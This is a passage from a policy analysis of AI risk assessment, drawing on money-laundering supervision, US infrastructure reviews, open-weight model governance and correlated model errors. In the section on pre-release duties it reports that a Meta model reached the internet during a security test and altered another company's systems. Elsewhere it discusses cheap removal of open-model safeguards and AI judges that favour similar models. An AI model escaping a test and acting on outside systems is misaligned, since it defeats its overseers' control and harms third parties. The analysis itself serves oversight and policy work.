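The following ratings are the author's own. They show how the method would work, and better evidence could change any of them.

An assessment has to begin with a particular harm, because a group that is dangerous in one way may be harmless in another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) divides AI risks to infrastructure into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. The example covers only the first two. The harm is a cyberattack in the next year that interrupts an essential service, such as hospital care, where the attacker either uses an AI model or breaks in through one.

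Threat, vulnerability and consequence each receive a score from 1 to 3. Strong safeguards leave a third of the inherent risk, partial safeguards leave two-thirds, and weak safeguards leave all of it:

residual risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence × share left by safeguards

Scores up to 6 are low, those above 6 and up to 12 are medium, and those above 12 are high. The first three groups in the table belong to the AI industry, and the fourth to the sectors that use AI.

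| Group | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Inherent risk | Safeguards | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers that serve their own models | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 (high) | Partial | 12 (medium) |
| Open-weight developers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 (high) | Weak | 18 (high) |
| Model hosts | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 (medium) | Partial | 8 (medium) |
| Deployers in critical services | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 (medium) | Partial | 8 (medium) |

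Frontier developers score 3 for threat because attackers want the most capable models, and 3 for consequence because those models could help with the most damaging attacks. They score only 2 for vulnerability because an attacker has to work through the developer's servers, where filters and monitoring stop some misuse but not all.

Open-weight models attract attackers because nobody monitors how they are used. Their developers score 3 for vulnerability because users can alter the models, which makes safeguards weak. They score 2 for consequence because their models are somewhat less capable than the best private ones.

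The scores for hosts are based on the assumption that hosts mainly offer open-weight models and know little about their customers. Their threat score is only 2 because an attacker who wanted privacy might prefer to run a model at home. Deployers score 3 for consequence because a hospital's patients, for example, would suffer directly. Their threat score is 2 because attackers can often get into a hospital's computers without going through an AI system. The safeguards are partial because staff can return to manual methods for some tasks.

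Changing a single rating can change these results. If an expert rated the threat to open-weight models as 2 instead of 3, their residual risk would fall from 18 (high) to 12 (medium). If frontier developers' safeguards were strong instead of partial, their score would fall to 6 (low). A supervisor who published only the final labels would hide how much they depended on one expert's opinion.

### From ratings to supervision

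Frontier developers are few and have a high inherent risk, so a supervisor could assign a permanent team to each one. Their medium residual rating would not justify withdrawing the team, because that rating depends on safeguards that somebody has to keep testing.

Closer supervision can't always reduce the risk in the sectors with the highest residual ratings. Open-weight developers have the highest residual risk, but watching them more closely would help mainly before a release, when officials could test how a model behaves with its safeguards removed and ask the developer to delay or limit the release. Once the weights are public, they might achieve more by helping hosts detect attackers and helping hospitals defend themselves.

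Hosts suit a thematic inspection, in which one team asks all of them how they check their customers and handle suspicious requests. There are too many deployers to inspect this way. A health regulator, for example, could instead ask every hospital to complete a short yearly return, inspect a random sample of hospitals, and investigate after an incident. It could also assess the largest hospital groups individually, since an attack on one of them would affect the most patients.

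The evidence for these ratings is in many different hands.

| Rating | Evidence it needs | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Attempts to misuse models, as a share of all use; the tools that caught attackers used | Developers and hosts that keep logs; police and intelligence agencies |
| Vulnerability | Who can get access to a model; how easily users can remove its safeguards; which vital systems it connects to | Developers, hosts and outside evaluators; deployers for their own connections |
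| Consequence | How many people depend on a service; how long it can run without AI | Deployers and the regulators of their sectors |
| Safeguards | Results of simulated attacks; blocked accounts; emergency drills | Each firm, and any evaluator it admits |

The largest gap is in open-weight models that people run on their own computers, because nobody has a full record of how people use them. Even where records exist, each holder sees only part of the problem. A frontier developer may know how many hackers it blocked, but not how many of them then used another model. If the police catch a hacker, they may know which model the hacker used. To combine these records, an authority would need a legal power to request them from all four groups.

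Officials would also have to decide how far to trust what firms say about their own safeguards. Ferwerda and Reuter note that a bank suffers when a customer defrauds it, so it has its own reasons to prevent fraud, but it may profit from laundering if nobody finds out. AI firms' incentives differ in a similar way. A hospital has a strong reason to prevent an attack through its own AI system, whereas a company that hosts AI systems loses little if one of its customers attacks a hospital. Officials should therefore check the host's account of its safeguards more carefully than the hospital's.

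### What eight countries' assessments achieved

Ferwerda and Reuter reviewed 11 national assessments published before 2020 by eight countries with important financial systems: Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries should have been among the best at such assessments. Ferwerda and Reuter compared the assessments' concepts, data, methods of analysis and results, and interviewed people who had worked on five of the countries' assessments. They required, at minimum, that an assessment show which sectors carried more risk than others.

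They found useful material in each country's work, but no assessment that was both well founded and comprehensive. Singapore and the United States did not rank the risks. The American assessment drew on about 5,000 closed cases, an unprecedented source in this field, but used them only for anecdotes and published no tables about them.

Seven of the eight countries assessed threats explicitly, but only Switzerland used the results to rate sectors, and Ferwerda and Reuter consider its formula debatable. Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom gave every sector the same threat score, so threat could not affect the ranking. Similarly, if all four AI groups had a threat score of 3, their order would depend entirely on the other scores.

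Four countries relied mainly on expert opinion but handled disagreement differently. Italy told its experts to reach a consensus. The Netherlands averaged its experts' scores, while the officials who wrote Canada's assessment heard the arguments and then chose an answer themselves. Only the Dutch assessment gave the number of experts consulted. The British assessment was the only one to acknowledge a bias in what officials knew: police had spent years investigating cash, so they probably overestimated its importance.

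Several countries also misread their data on suspicious transactions. Ferwerda and Reuter explain the mistake with a hypothetical case. Suppose 75% of all Canada's transactions involved money from the United States, as did half of its reports of suspicious transactions. The American share of reports could look alarming by itself, even though the other 25% of transactions would produce just as many reports. A transaction from elsewhere would therefore be three times as likely to be reported as suspicious.

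Labels such as "high risk" meant different things in different countries. Canada gave that label to 16 of 27 sectors and products, and the United Kingdom to 3 of 12. Canada rated inherent risk, which partly explains the difference, but neither country defined "high" in a way that allows comparison.

Ferwerda and Reuter doubt that experts can estimate inherent risk. To rate Italian casinos, an expert would have to imagine a country with no controls against money laundering. Criminals there would probably use banks instead of casinos, because banks are quicker and more convenient. Casinos might therefore carry less risk without controls than with them.

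The AI ratings have the same problem. If no model had safeguards, an attacker would probably choose the most capable one, which a frontier developer runs on its own servers. The threat score for open-weight developers might then fall from 3 to 1, which would lower their inherent risk from 18 to 6, below their residual risk of 18. AI has one advantage here, because a developer can remove a model's safeguards in a laboratory and measure what the model can do. But this test does not show which model attackers would choose.

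An assessment also has to help someone make a decision. The Dutch assessment put banks and insurers in the same category although they have different regulators, so neither regulator could tell how much of the risk came from the firms it supervised. Italy's assessment did this much better, covering 20 sectors and setting out which of four kinds of action deserved priority in each.

The assessments may have been poor partly because some governments were only trying to satisfy FATF. A participant told Ferwerda and Reuter that after his country published its assessment, no agency commented on it or asked him to explain the findings. FATF's evaluators had nonetheless given high marks to the assessments of all six countries they had reviewed by 2019. In a sample of 59 evaluations that FATF analysed, only 24% of financial supervisors and 7% of supervisors of businesses such as casinos and law firms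 had an up-to-date assessment of their own.

The World Bank, which published Ferwerda and Reuter's study, has supported more than 100 countries in their work against money laundering. In the foreword, Jean Pesme, the Bank's global director for finance, writes that its technical teams define and analyse the risks differently from the two researchers, and calls such differences healthy. In one of the Bank's workshop exercises, experts imagine advertising their country to a criminal and recommending the best way to launder money there. According to Ferwerda and Reuter, this has often led to more realistic conclusions than filling in the Bank's spreadsheets. An AI supervisor could question security experts in the same way, asking which model they would use to attack a hospital and how they would get access to it.

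The Bank's method also looks for the weakest part of a country's defences. Good detection by banks achieves little if the office that receives their reports cannot process them. For AI, this would mean checking whether anyone reads the incident reports that developers must now file, and whether that person can warn organisations at risk, such as hospitals, in time.

### Seventeen assessments of AI in American infrastructure

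The United States has already tried assessing AI risk in the sectors of the economy that use AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave nine federal departments and agencies 90 days to report on AI risks to critical infrastructure. They produced 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors such as water, energy and health care, and one subsector, elections. CISA coordinated the work.

GAO checked whether each assessment carried out six basic steps.

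| Step | Assessments that completed it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of each risk | 0 |
| Identify safeguards | 16 |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 |

Together, the agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and nearly every agency named sensible safeguards, such as testing systems before use or keeping a backup. But only one assessment included an estimate of how likely a harmful event was. Without such an estimate, an agency could not say which risks were largest and had no good basis for deciding which safeguards to adopt first. The illustrative AI ratings are only slightly better, because no one can work out from a threat score of 3 how many attacks to expect.

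Agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, how fast AI was changing and the lack of data about its use in their sectors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, was also at fault because its instructions had not asked agencies to estimate the likelihood of risks or match safeguards to them. CISA's revised August 2024 template corrected some of these omissions but still did not fully cover likelihood.

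CISA did compare the assessments across sectors to find common uses and risks, and DHS used the comparison to write safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. This is a modest example of using information about individual sectors to advise all of them.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly complete its instructions and share them with every agency. DHS agreed and expected to finish by 31 March 2025, but that month a new executive order began a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS paused the related work. According to GAO, by February 2026 DHS had moved its estimate to 31 March 2027. Biden's order no longer requires agencies to report on AI every year, although a 2021 law still requires them to assess risks to their sectors in general.

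CISA has also lost some of its capacity for this kind of work. It ended six free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators, citing its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). The agency also isn't part of the White House's AI task force, and experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

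Another proposal would make AI itself a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that recommends this to protect models and data centres from cyberattacks. CISA would then have to assess risks to the AI industry as a whole, but it would mainly be protecting the industry from attackers and might pay less attention to the harm that the industry's products could do to everyone else.

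### When a high rating drives customers away

A sector rating can change how private companies behave, even if officials intended it only as a guide for themselves. In banking, "de-risking" means dropping or refusing a whole class of customers because the class has a reputation for high risk.

This can be rational for the bank. Suppose a small charity's account earns the bank €500 a year and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of leading to a €100 million fine. The expected cost of the fine is €1,000 a year, twice what the account earns. The bank could investigate the charity and perhaps find that its risk is far lower, but the investigation might cost more than €500.

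FATF warns that excessive demands can make it unprofitable to serve charities and other customers who bring in little income. These customers may then turn to unregulated services, where officials cannot see their transactions, and the overall risk of money laundering may rise. American banking supervisors have reminded banks that charities as a group do not present a uniform or unacceptably high risk.

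In February 2025 FATF changed its standards, partly to discourage this kind of excess. FATF (2025) explains that Recommendation 1, the rule behind the risk-based approach, now requires safeguards to be "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it. Countries must allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. Supervisors must consider the safeguards a firm already has, so that the firm does not do more than it needs to. Dealing with a customer remotely used to be an example of a potentially higher risk, but is now one only if the firm lacks suitable safeguards. In June 2025 FATF followed this with new guidance on access to financial services, according to The Paypers' *FATF updates guidance on financial inclusion and AML measures* (2025).

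These changes are good evidence that FATF considers the problem serious, but they don't show how many customers banks have dropped because of a sector's rating, or how much money laundering became harder to detect as a result.

An official "high risk" label for open-weight AI could have similar effects. Cloud companies might refuse to host any open-weight model, and insurers might refuse to cover hospitals that use one. Some users would then run the models on their own machines, where no host could notice someone preparing an attack. A hospital that had chosen an open-weight model to keep its patients' data in the building might have to send the data to an outside company.

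The comparison with banking has limits. The largest models need expensive hardware, so refusals by hosts would stop some attackers altogether, and this might outweigh the loss of visibility. But a supervisor who issues such a label should at least find out where the refused users go.

Smaller groups would reduce the damage. A university that publishes a small translation model is an open-weight developer, but for cyberattacks it might score 1 for threat, 3 for vulnerability and 1 for consequence. Its residual risk would be 3, which is low even with no safeguards, compared with 18 for a company that publishes a model good at hacking. FATF's new treatment of remote customers suggests that ratings could also depend on how an organisation uses a model, as well as how it obtained it. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on well-protected machines has safeguards that its rating should reflect,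 even though the model's developer cannot provide them.

### How an AI assessment could do better

Supporters of risk assessment can point out that the critics were judging first attempts. Ferwerda and Reuter agree that no country had a proven model to copy and that trying different approaches was healthy. They also think the process is valuable even when the document is weak, because it brings together agencies that would not otherwise share what they know. Both have seen this happen while helping to prepare an assessment. Governments may also have kept some of their best evidence secret, as Canada and Italy did with their more sensitive results, though this would not excuse a poor method.

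The method has developed since then. FATF's *Money Laundering National Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), updated in August 2025, draws on the experience of more than 90 countries, and a further toolkit offers help without prescribing a format. In a statement published with the toolkit, FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, argues that governments must understand their risks before they can direct resources to the crimes that do most harm. This is a strong argument for making an assessment, since officials with limited staff have to set priorities. But the resulting ratings may still be inaccurate, and nobody has yet repeated Ferwerda and Reuter's review on assessments that use the new guidance.

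An AI authority could avoid some of the earlier mistakes by starting with a decision, such as how to divide 100 inspectors among hosts, developers and hospitals. It could then replace scores from 1 to 3 with estimates that can be checked against events. Ferwerda and Reuter propose measuring money laundering risk as the number of laundering events multiplied by the money involved in each. For attacks on hospitals, the authority could multiply the expected number of attacks by the number of patients each one affects. If officials expect four attacks a year through hosted models, and each would disrupt care for 1,000 patients, the risk is 4,000 patients a year. The estimate might be badly wrong, but officials would know that after a year or two and could correct it.

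They would also need figures for ordinary use. Suppose one host blocks 500 hacking attempts among a billion requests, and another blocks 100 among ten million. The first blocks five times as many attempts, but the second blocks 10 per million requests compared with 0.5, a rate 20 times as high. The second host may attract proportionally more hackers, or it may be better at catching them.

Officials could test firms' safeguards directly by posing as customers. In a 2011 World Bank study that Ferwerda and Reuter describe, researchers emailed firms that set up companies for clients and asked for a company whose true owner would be hard to trace. Firms in the United States and the United Kingdom were much more willing to break the rules than firms in the British Virgin Islands and the Bahamas, which had far worse reputations. An AI supervisor could open accounts with many hosts, make the same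 suspicious requests to each, and record which hosts noticed. The results might contradict some experts' opinions.

The authority would have to reassess all the groups together. If frontier developers improved their safeguards from partial to strong, their residual risk in the illustrative assessment would fall from 12 to 6. But if some of the attackers they turned away went to model hosts and raised the threat there from 2 to 3, the hosts' residual risk would rise from 8 to 12, even though the hosts had changed nothing. A supervisor responsible only for frontier developers would miss that increase.

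FATF's method groups firms by shared traits such as their customers and products, so an assessment of this kind could rate hosts and hospitals accurately without revealing that half the hospitals depended on a single host. An AI authority would also have to find out who supplies whom.

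## Open-weight models after release

In the illustrative assessment, open-weight developers had the highest residual risk because anyone can alter a model once its weights are public. The developer's supervisor then loses most of its influence over the model. Whether this calls for a sector-level authority depends on how dangerous the released models are, who uses them, and what anyone else could do about them.

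### What a supervisor can still require

Before release, a supervisor can test a model without its safeguards, delay or limit its publication, and require the developer to change the training or justify in writing why it wants to publish the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that the EU's code of practice concentrates on this stage for open models. Misuse is hard to monitor after release, so the code encourages developers to build in safeguards early, document the model and warn the companies that will build on it.

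After release, the developer cannot recall downloaded copies or monitor their use. It could publish a corrected version, but this would help only people who installed it, and the developer cannot keep the safeguards in other copies working. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often missed the change.

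After release, the licence still gives the developer some control. According to TechInformed, the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from certain businesses that host its Kimi K3 model for customers, but exempts companies that use the model only internally. A licence also does little to stop someone who is willing to break it and hard to sue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

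### Tracing restrictions through two million repositories

Licence restrictions would be more useful to a supervisor if they stayed with a model as people adapted it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, tested whether they do. In October 2025 they collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

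People often adapt an open model before they use it. One person might train it further on medical texts, another might merge the result with a second model, and a third might compress the merged model to fit on a laptop. The laptop version is three steps removed from the original. Xu and colleagues reconstructed these family trees from the repositories' tags, descriptions and names, and found 1,033,781 links between models. When they checked their results against an AI judge's reading of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links the method reported were correct, and the method found about 94% of the links that existed.

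A program then searched the licences for ethical restrictions, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or malware. Xu and colleagues identified 1,916 original models with restrictions of this kind and followed their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps. The share of descendants that still publicly showed a restriction had a half-life of 1.31 steps:

share = 0.5^(steps ÷ 1.31)

The study also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records which licence terms applied. The records were inadequate if a model had no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it was made by merging models with conflicting licences and the conflict had not been resolved.

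| Steps from the original | Still show a restriction (from the formula) | Records good enough to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

The last column can be higher than the middle one because a model may have clear records but no restriction, for example if someone has republished it under a permissive licence.

Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the number of steps at which fewer than 20% of models have adequate records, and they put it at seven. A cutoff of 10% also gives seven, and a cutoff of 30% gives six. The term makes the records sound better than they are, because 62% of models already have inadequate records after one step.

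The same decline does not occur everywhere that people share software freely. On PyPI, the main library of Python packages, licences became less strict over the first two steps and then levelled off. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas developers who adapt a model need not name its parent. The comparison is loose, because for PyPI the researchers measured how strict the licences were, and for Hugging Face they measured whether anyone could still find the restrictions.

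The study also simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose. Under one rule, a model without a licence would inherit the terms of its ancestors. This would not move the horizon if the site enforced it in fewer than half of cases, partly because many model families have no licence to inherit. Another rule would require every model to declare its terms, and would treat a model as restricted if it had nothing to inherit. With 75% enforcement, this rule would move the horizon to about 20 steps on average. It would improve the records but would not show whether anyone obeys the default terms.

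The audit covers one website at one time, and the descendants it followed are only about 6% of the repositories. It leaves out models that companies adapt and keep private. A legal duty may also continue after its public record has disappeared. Most importantly, Xu and colleagues measured documentation rather than harm, and a model can be harmless without a licence or misused despite complete records. The audit is good evidence that a supervisor could not use public records to find all the descendants of a dangerous model, but it does not show how many dangerous models there are.

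### How far open models trail private ones

The danger from released copies depends partly on how close they come to the best private models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capability index. It had earlier estimated a gap of three months, or 7 points.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a different index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

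These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on material that resembles the public questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

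A supervisor can treat the gap as a rough warning period. Once a private model shows a dangerous ability, an open model may have it within a few months. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Holding back a private model can therefore give hospitals and banks time to prepare, but probably not much.

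### Evidence of adoption

The comparison with Mythos Preview comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their finding that companies adopt the models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

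Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A supervisor who went through Alibaba's customer accounts would therefore not find either company.

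The committees conclude that Chinese open models are already in wide use across the American economy but that much of this use is "hard to track". A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy. The three examples show that large businesses rely on these models, but not how many do. The committees' main concern is American dependence on China, a separate problem from criminals' misuse of open models.

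Download counts cover more models but are hard to interpret. Chinese developers accounted for 44% of Hugging Face downloads of popular new models and American developers for 28%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used downloads to judge the reach of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after its release, it had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. Officials can collect these figures without the developer's cooperation, but a single download could serve one hobbyist or all of Airbnb's customers.

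The committees also give an example of harm, in which an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a freely available hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals use open models in serious attacks, though the attacker might have succeeded with a private model or without AI.

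### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to reduce the danger from Kimi K3.1 Pro before anyone could download it. The model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During that training, it became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks among the training exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish, kept the general programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts.

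In Moonshot's test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and gets up to three attempts at each. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
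| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them its score would have been 57.2 points higher than K3's, so they cancelled only about a sixth of the increase. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers had found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, although its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's, so any reassurance from K3's weak hacking scores was soon out of date.

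Moonshot's experiment is still evidence that work before release can have a lasting effect. Every downloaded copy of the model starts out without the knowledge Moonshot removed, whereas a filter on the developer's servers does not come with the download. The experiment does not show how much effort a user would need to restore that knowledge.

The scores also show why one company's restraint may achieve little. The cuts made K3.1 Pro score lower than DeepSeek's model on this test instead of higher, but an attacker could simply use DeepSeek's model. The benefit of Moonshot's decision depended on what its competitors had published, and a supervisor responsible only for Moonshot might have no reason to examine that.

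### Relying on duties before release

One answer is to hold open-weight developers to the same duties as other developers and to enforce those duties before the weights are published. MacCarthy (2026) argues for much of this approach in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In August 2026 the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left out open models. Meta's private model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from the same rigorous tests.

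Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, so a common objection is that these safeguards are pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of private models. They can, but a private model's developer may notice the misuse and close the account. A better reply is that officials can test the open model without its safeguards and forbid its release if the result is bad enough. This test remains useful whatever users do later.

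MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail their tests and to enforce the ban through Hugging Face and the cloud companies that host models. This is more practical because the best open models are so large. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. But smaller models keep improving, and enforcing a ban through hosts requires an authority with powers over companies other than the developer.

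### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues would have developers publish a model only with credible evidence that they had dealt with its risks, and withhold it or restrict access if there were credible threats of misuse. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a more specific, three-tier scheme proposed by Chen Bing, a Chinese academic. Developers would only have to register basic models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

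Tiers would preserve many benefits of openness. In *The State of Open Source AI*, Mozilla (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. These projects need models that people can adapt and run themselves, but the models don't need to be capable of hacking a bank. Openness can also make the public safer. Moonshot argues that its model will help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and outside researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission.

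Demonstrating that a model is safe to release is difficult when nobody can reverse the release. A model that fails a test of hacking ability today might pass next year with better tools, and its weights will still be available. The safety standard also has to be the same for all developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release, and that Meta published its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

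Moonshot's own rule is that its open models should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. It justified releasing K3.1 Pro partly by saying that the model was behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. This is a sensible way to avoid a sudden increase in risk, but it sets no upper limit on how dangerous open models can become. If closed models became ten times as dangerous, the same reasoning would let open models follow three months later. A public authority could instead define the tiers by what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out a whole attack without human help.

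### Watching the spread and strengthening defences

The remaining approach assumes that some dangerous models will become available whatever governments do. Officials would track which abilities have spread and help likely victims protect themselves. This is the only remedy Ball and Ramakrishnan endorse without much hesitation for systems behind the frontier.

In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A software company could respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, which would protect users against every model, open or private.

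To track the spread of open-weight models, the House chairs recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. A hospital could then discover that its record-keeping software contained a model with a known fault. Criminals would not file such lists, though. Officials would also need to word their warnings carefully, because a blanket warning could lead hosts to refuse all open models and push some users onto private machines.

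Defences also have limits. A software update can block a cyberattack but would do nothing against a pathogen. Hospitals may be slow to install updates because they can't easily shut down their systems. Relying on defences also makes potential victims pay for risks that developers create, unless governments or developers contribute to the cost.

### Developers in other countries

Any duty on developers works only where a government can enforce it. By Raschka's measure, an American ban on open releases by American companies would not have changed the open frontier in early December 2026, because the leading open model was Chinese. If Beijing had kept China's best models private, the best remaining open model would have been at most 177 days behind the private frontier instead of 93, an added delay of up to 84 days.

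Cheung and Wang find that the United States has no legal way to control model weights once a developer has published them. A January 2025 rule on exports of model weights exempted published weights, and the government rescinded the rule before it took effect. China has strong reasons to favour openness. It has far less computing power than the United States, and developers around the world improve the models it releases. Chinese companies also gain attention, investment and perhaps customers for their cloud services, according to Tech Policy Press.

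China may limit the release of its most advanced models. Its Ministry of Commerce has discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, although tiered release is not yet law. MacCarthy thinks that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet its safety requirements to enter the American market. An American company such as Airbnb would probably obey such a rule, but an attacker in a third country would not, so the rule would reduce misuse mainly if it persuaded Chinese developers to change what they publish.

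### Data that would settle the question

Much of this disagreement is about facts that officials could collect. It would be most useful to record, for each serious attack, which model was involved, whether it was open, whether anyone had altered it and where it ran. Supervising hosts would help a great deal if most attackers rented open models from them, but if attackers ran the models on their own machines, officials would have to act before release or strengthen defences. Officials would also need to record attacks with private models, since counting only open-model attacks would not show whether openness made crime easier.

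Evaluators could measure how much a skilled team would have to spend to restore the abilities that a developer removed from a model like K3.1 Pro. If this cost nearly as much as training a new model, regulators could rely mainly on duties that apply before release. The House chairs put the cost of removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model at a few thousand dollars in computing. If restoring missing knowledge is just as cheap, removing it as Moonshot did will not stop a determined attacker, and the decision whether to publish a model at all matters much more.

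Officials also need to know how quickly likely victims can respond. If open models trail private ones by 93 days, hospitals that take 30 days to close a security hole revealed by a new private model can do so before an open model can find it. Hospitals that take 200 days will need either faster repairs or a later release of the open model.

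## Dependence on the same models and suppliers

A hospital that fixes its own security holes quickly may still lose its systems because of a fault at a supplier. If many hospitals or banks depend on that supplier, they could all lose their systems on the same day.

Dependence on the same models and suppliers creates three main risks: a common supplier may stop working, models from different suppliers may make the same mistakes, or attackers may find one flaw that works against everybody. Central banks often discuss all of these as "concentration", but the remedies differ. A second supplier is useful during an outage. It is less useful for catching mistakes if its model makes the same ones, and it may not help against an attack if both suppliers run the same vulnerable software. Most of the evidence comes from finance, so "sector" here usually means a part of the economy that uses AI.

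### When a common supplier stops working

The best-known example, which did not involve AI, is the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers on 19 July 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost about $5.4 billion. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that Canadian financial regulators cite the same figure in a case study of dependence on a few technology suppliers.

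An examiner at a single bank would probably have welcomed its use of CrowdStrike's software, a respected defence against hackers, and could have checked whether the bank had a recovery plan. But the bank's records would not have shown how many airlines, hospitals and other banks would need to recover on the same morning.

Recovery plans can depend on each other. Suppose banks and hospitals send 60% of their AI requests to one large provider and 40% to two small ones. Every customer of the large provider has a backup contract with a small one and has tested the switch. If the large provider fails, the small ones receive 100 requests for every 40 they normally handle. With 20% spare capacity, they can handle 48, which leaves room for only 8 of the large provider's 60. About 87% of its customers' requests would fail, even though an examiner would approve each customer's plan.

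The large provider's supervisor could press it to become more reliable, which would help everyone. But no one would discover that the backup plans could not all work at once unless someone collected them and asked the small providers how much capacity they had.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Buying from several developers protects against identical mistakes only if their models fail on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time.

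Models from the same company, or with the same design, tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that a model used to judge other models' answers gives higher scores to models similar to itself.

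This weakens the common safeguard of having a second model check the first. Suppose a hospital uses two models that each get 10% of cases wrong, and a doctor looks at every case on which they disagree. The doctor will miss an error only if both models give the same wrong answer.

| | Errors independent | Errors correlated |
|---|---|---|
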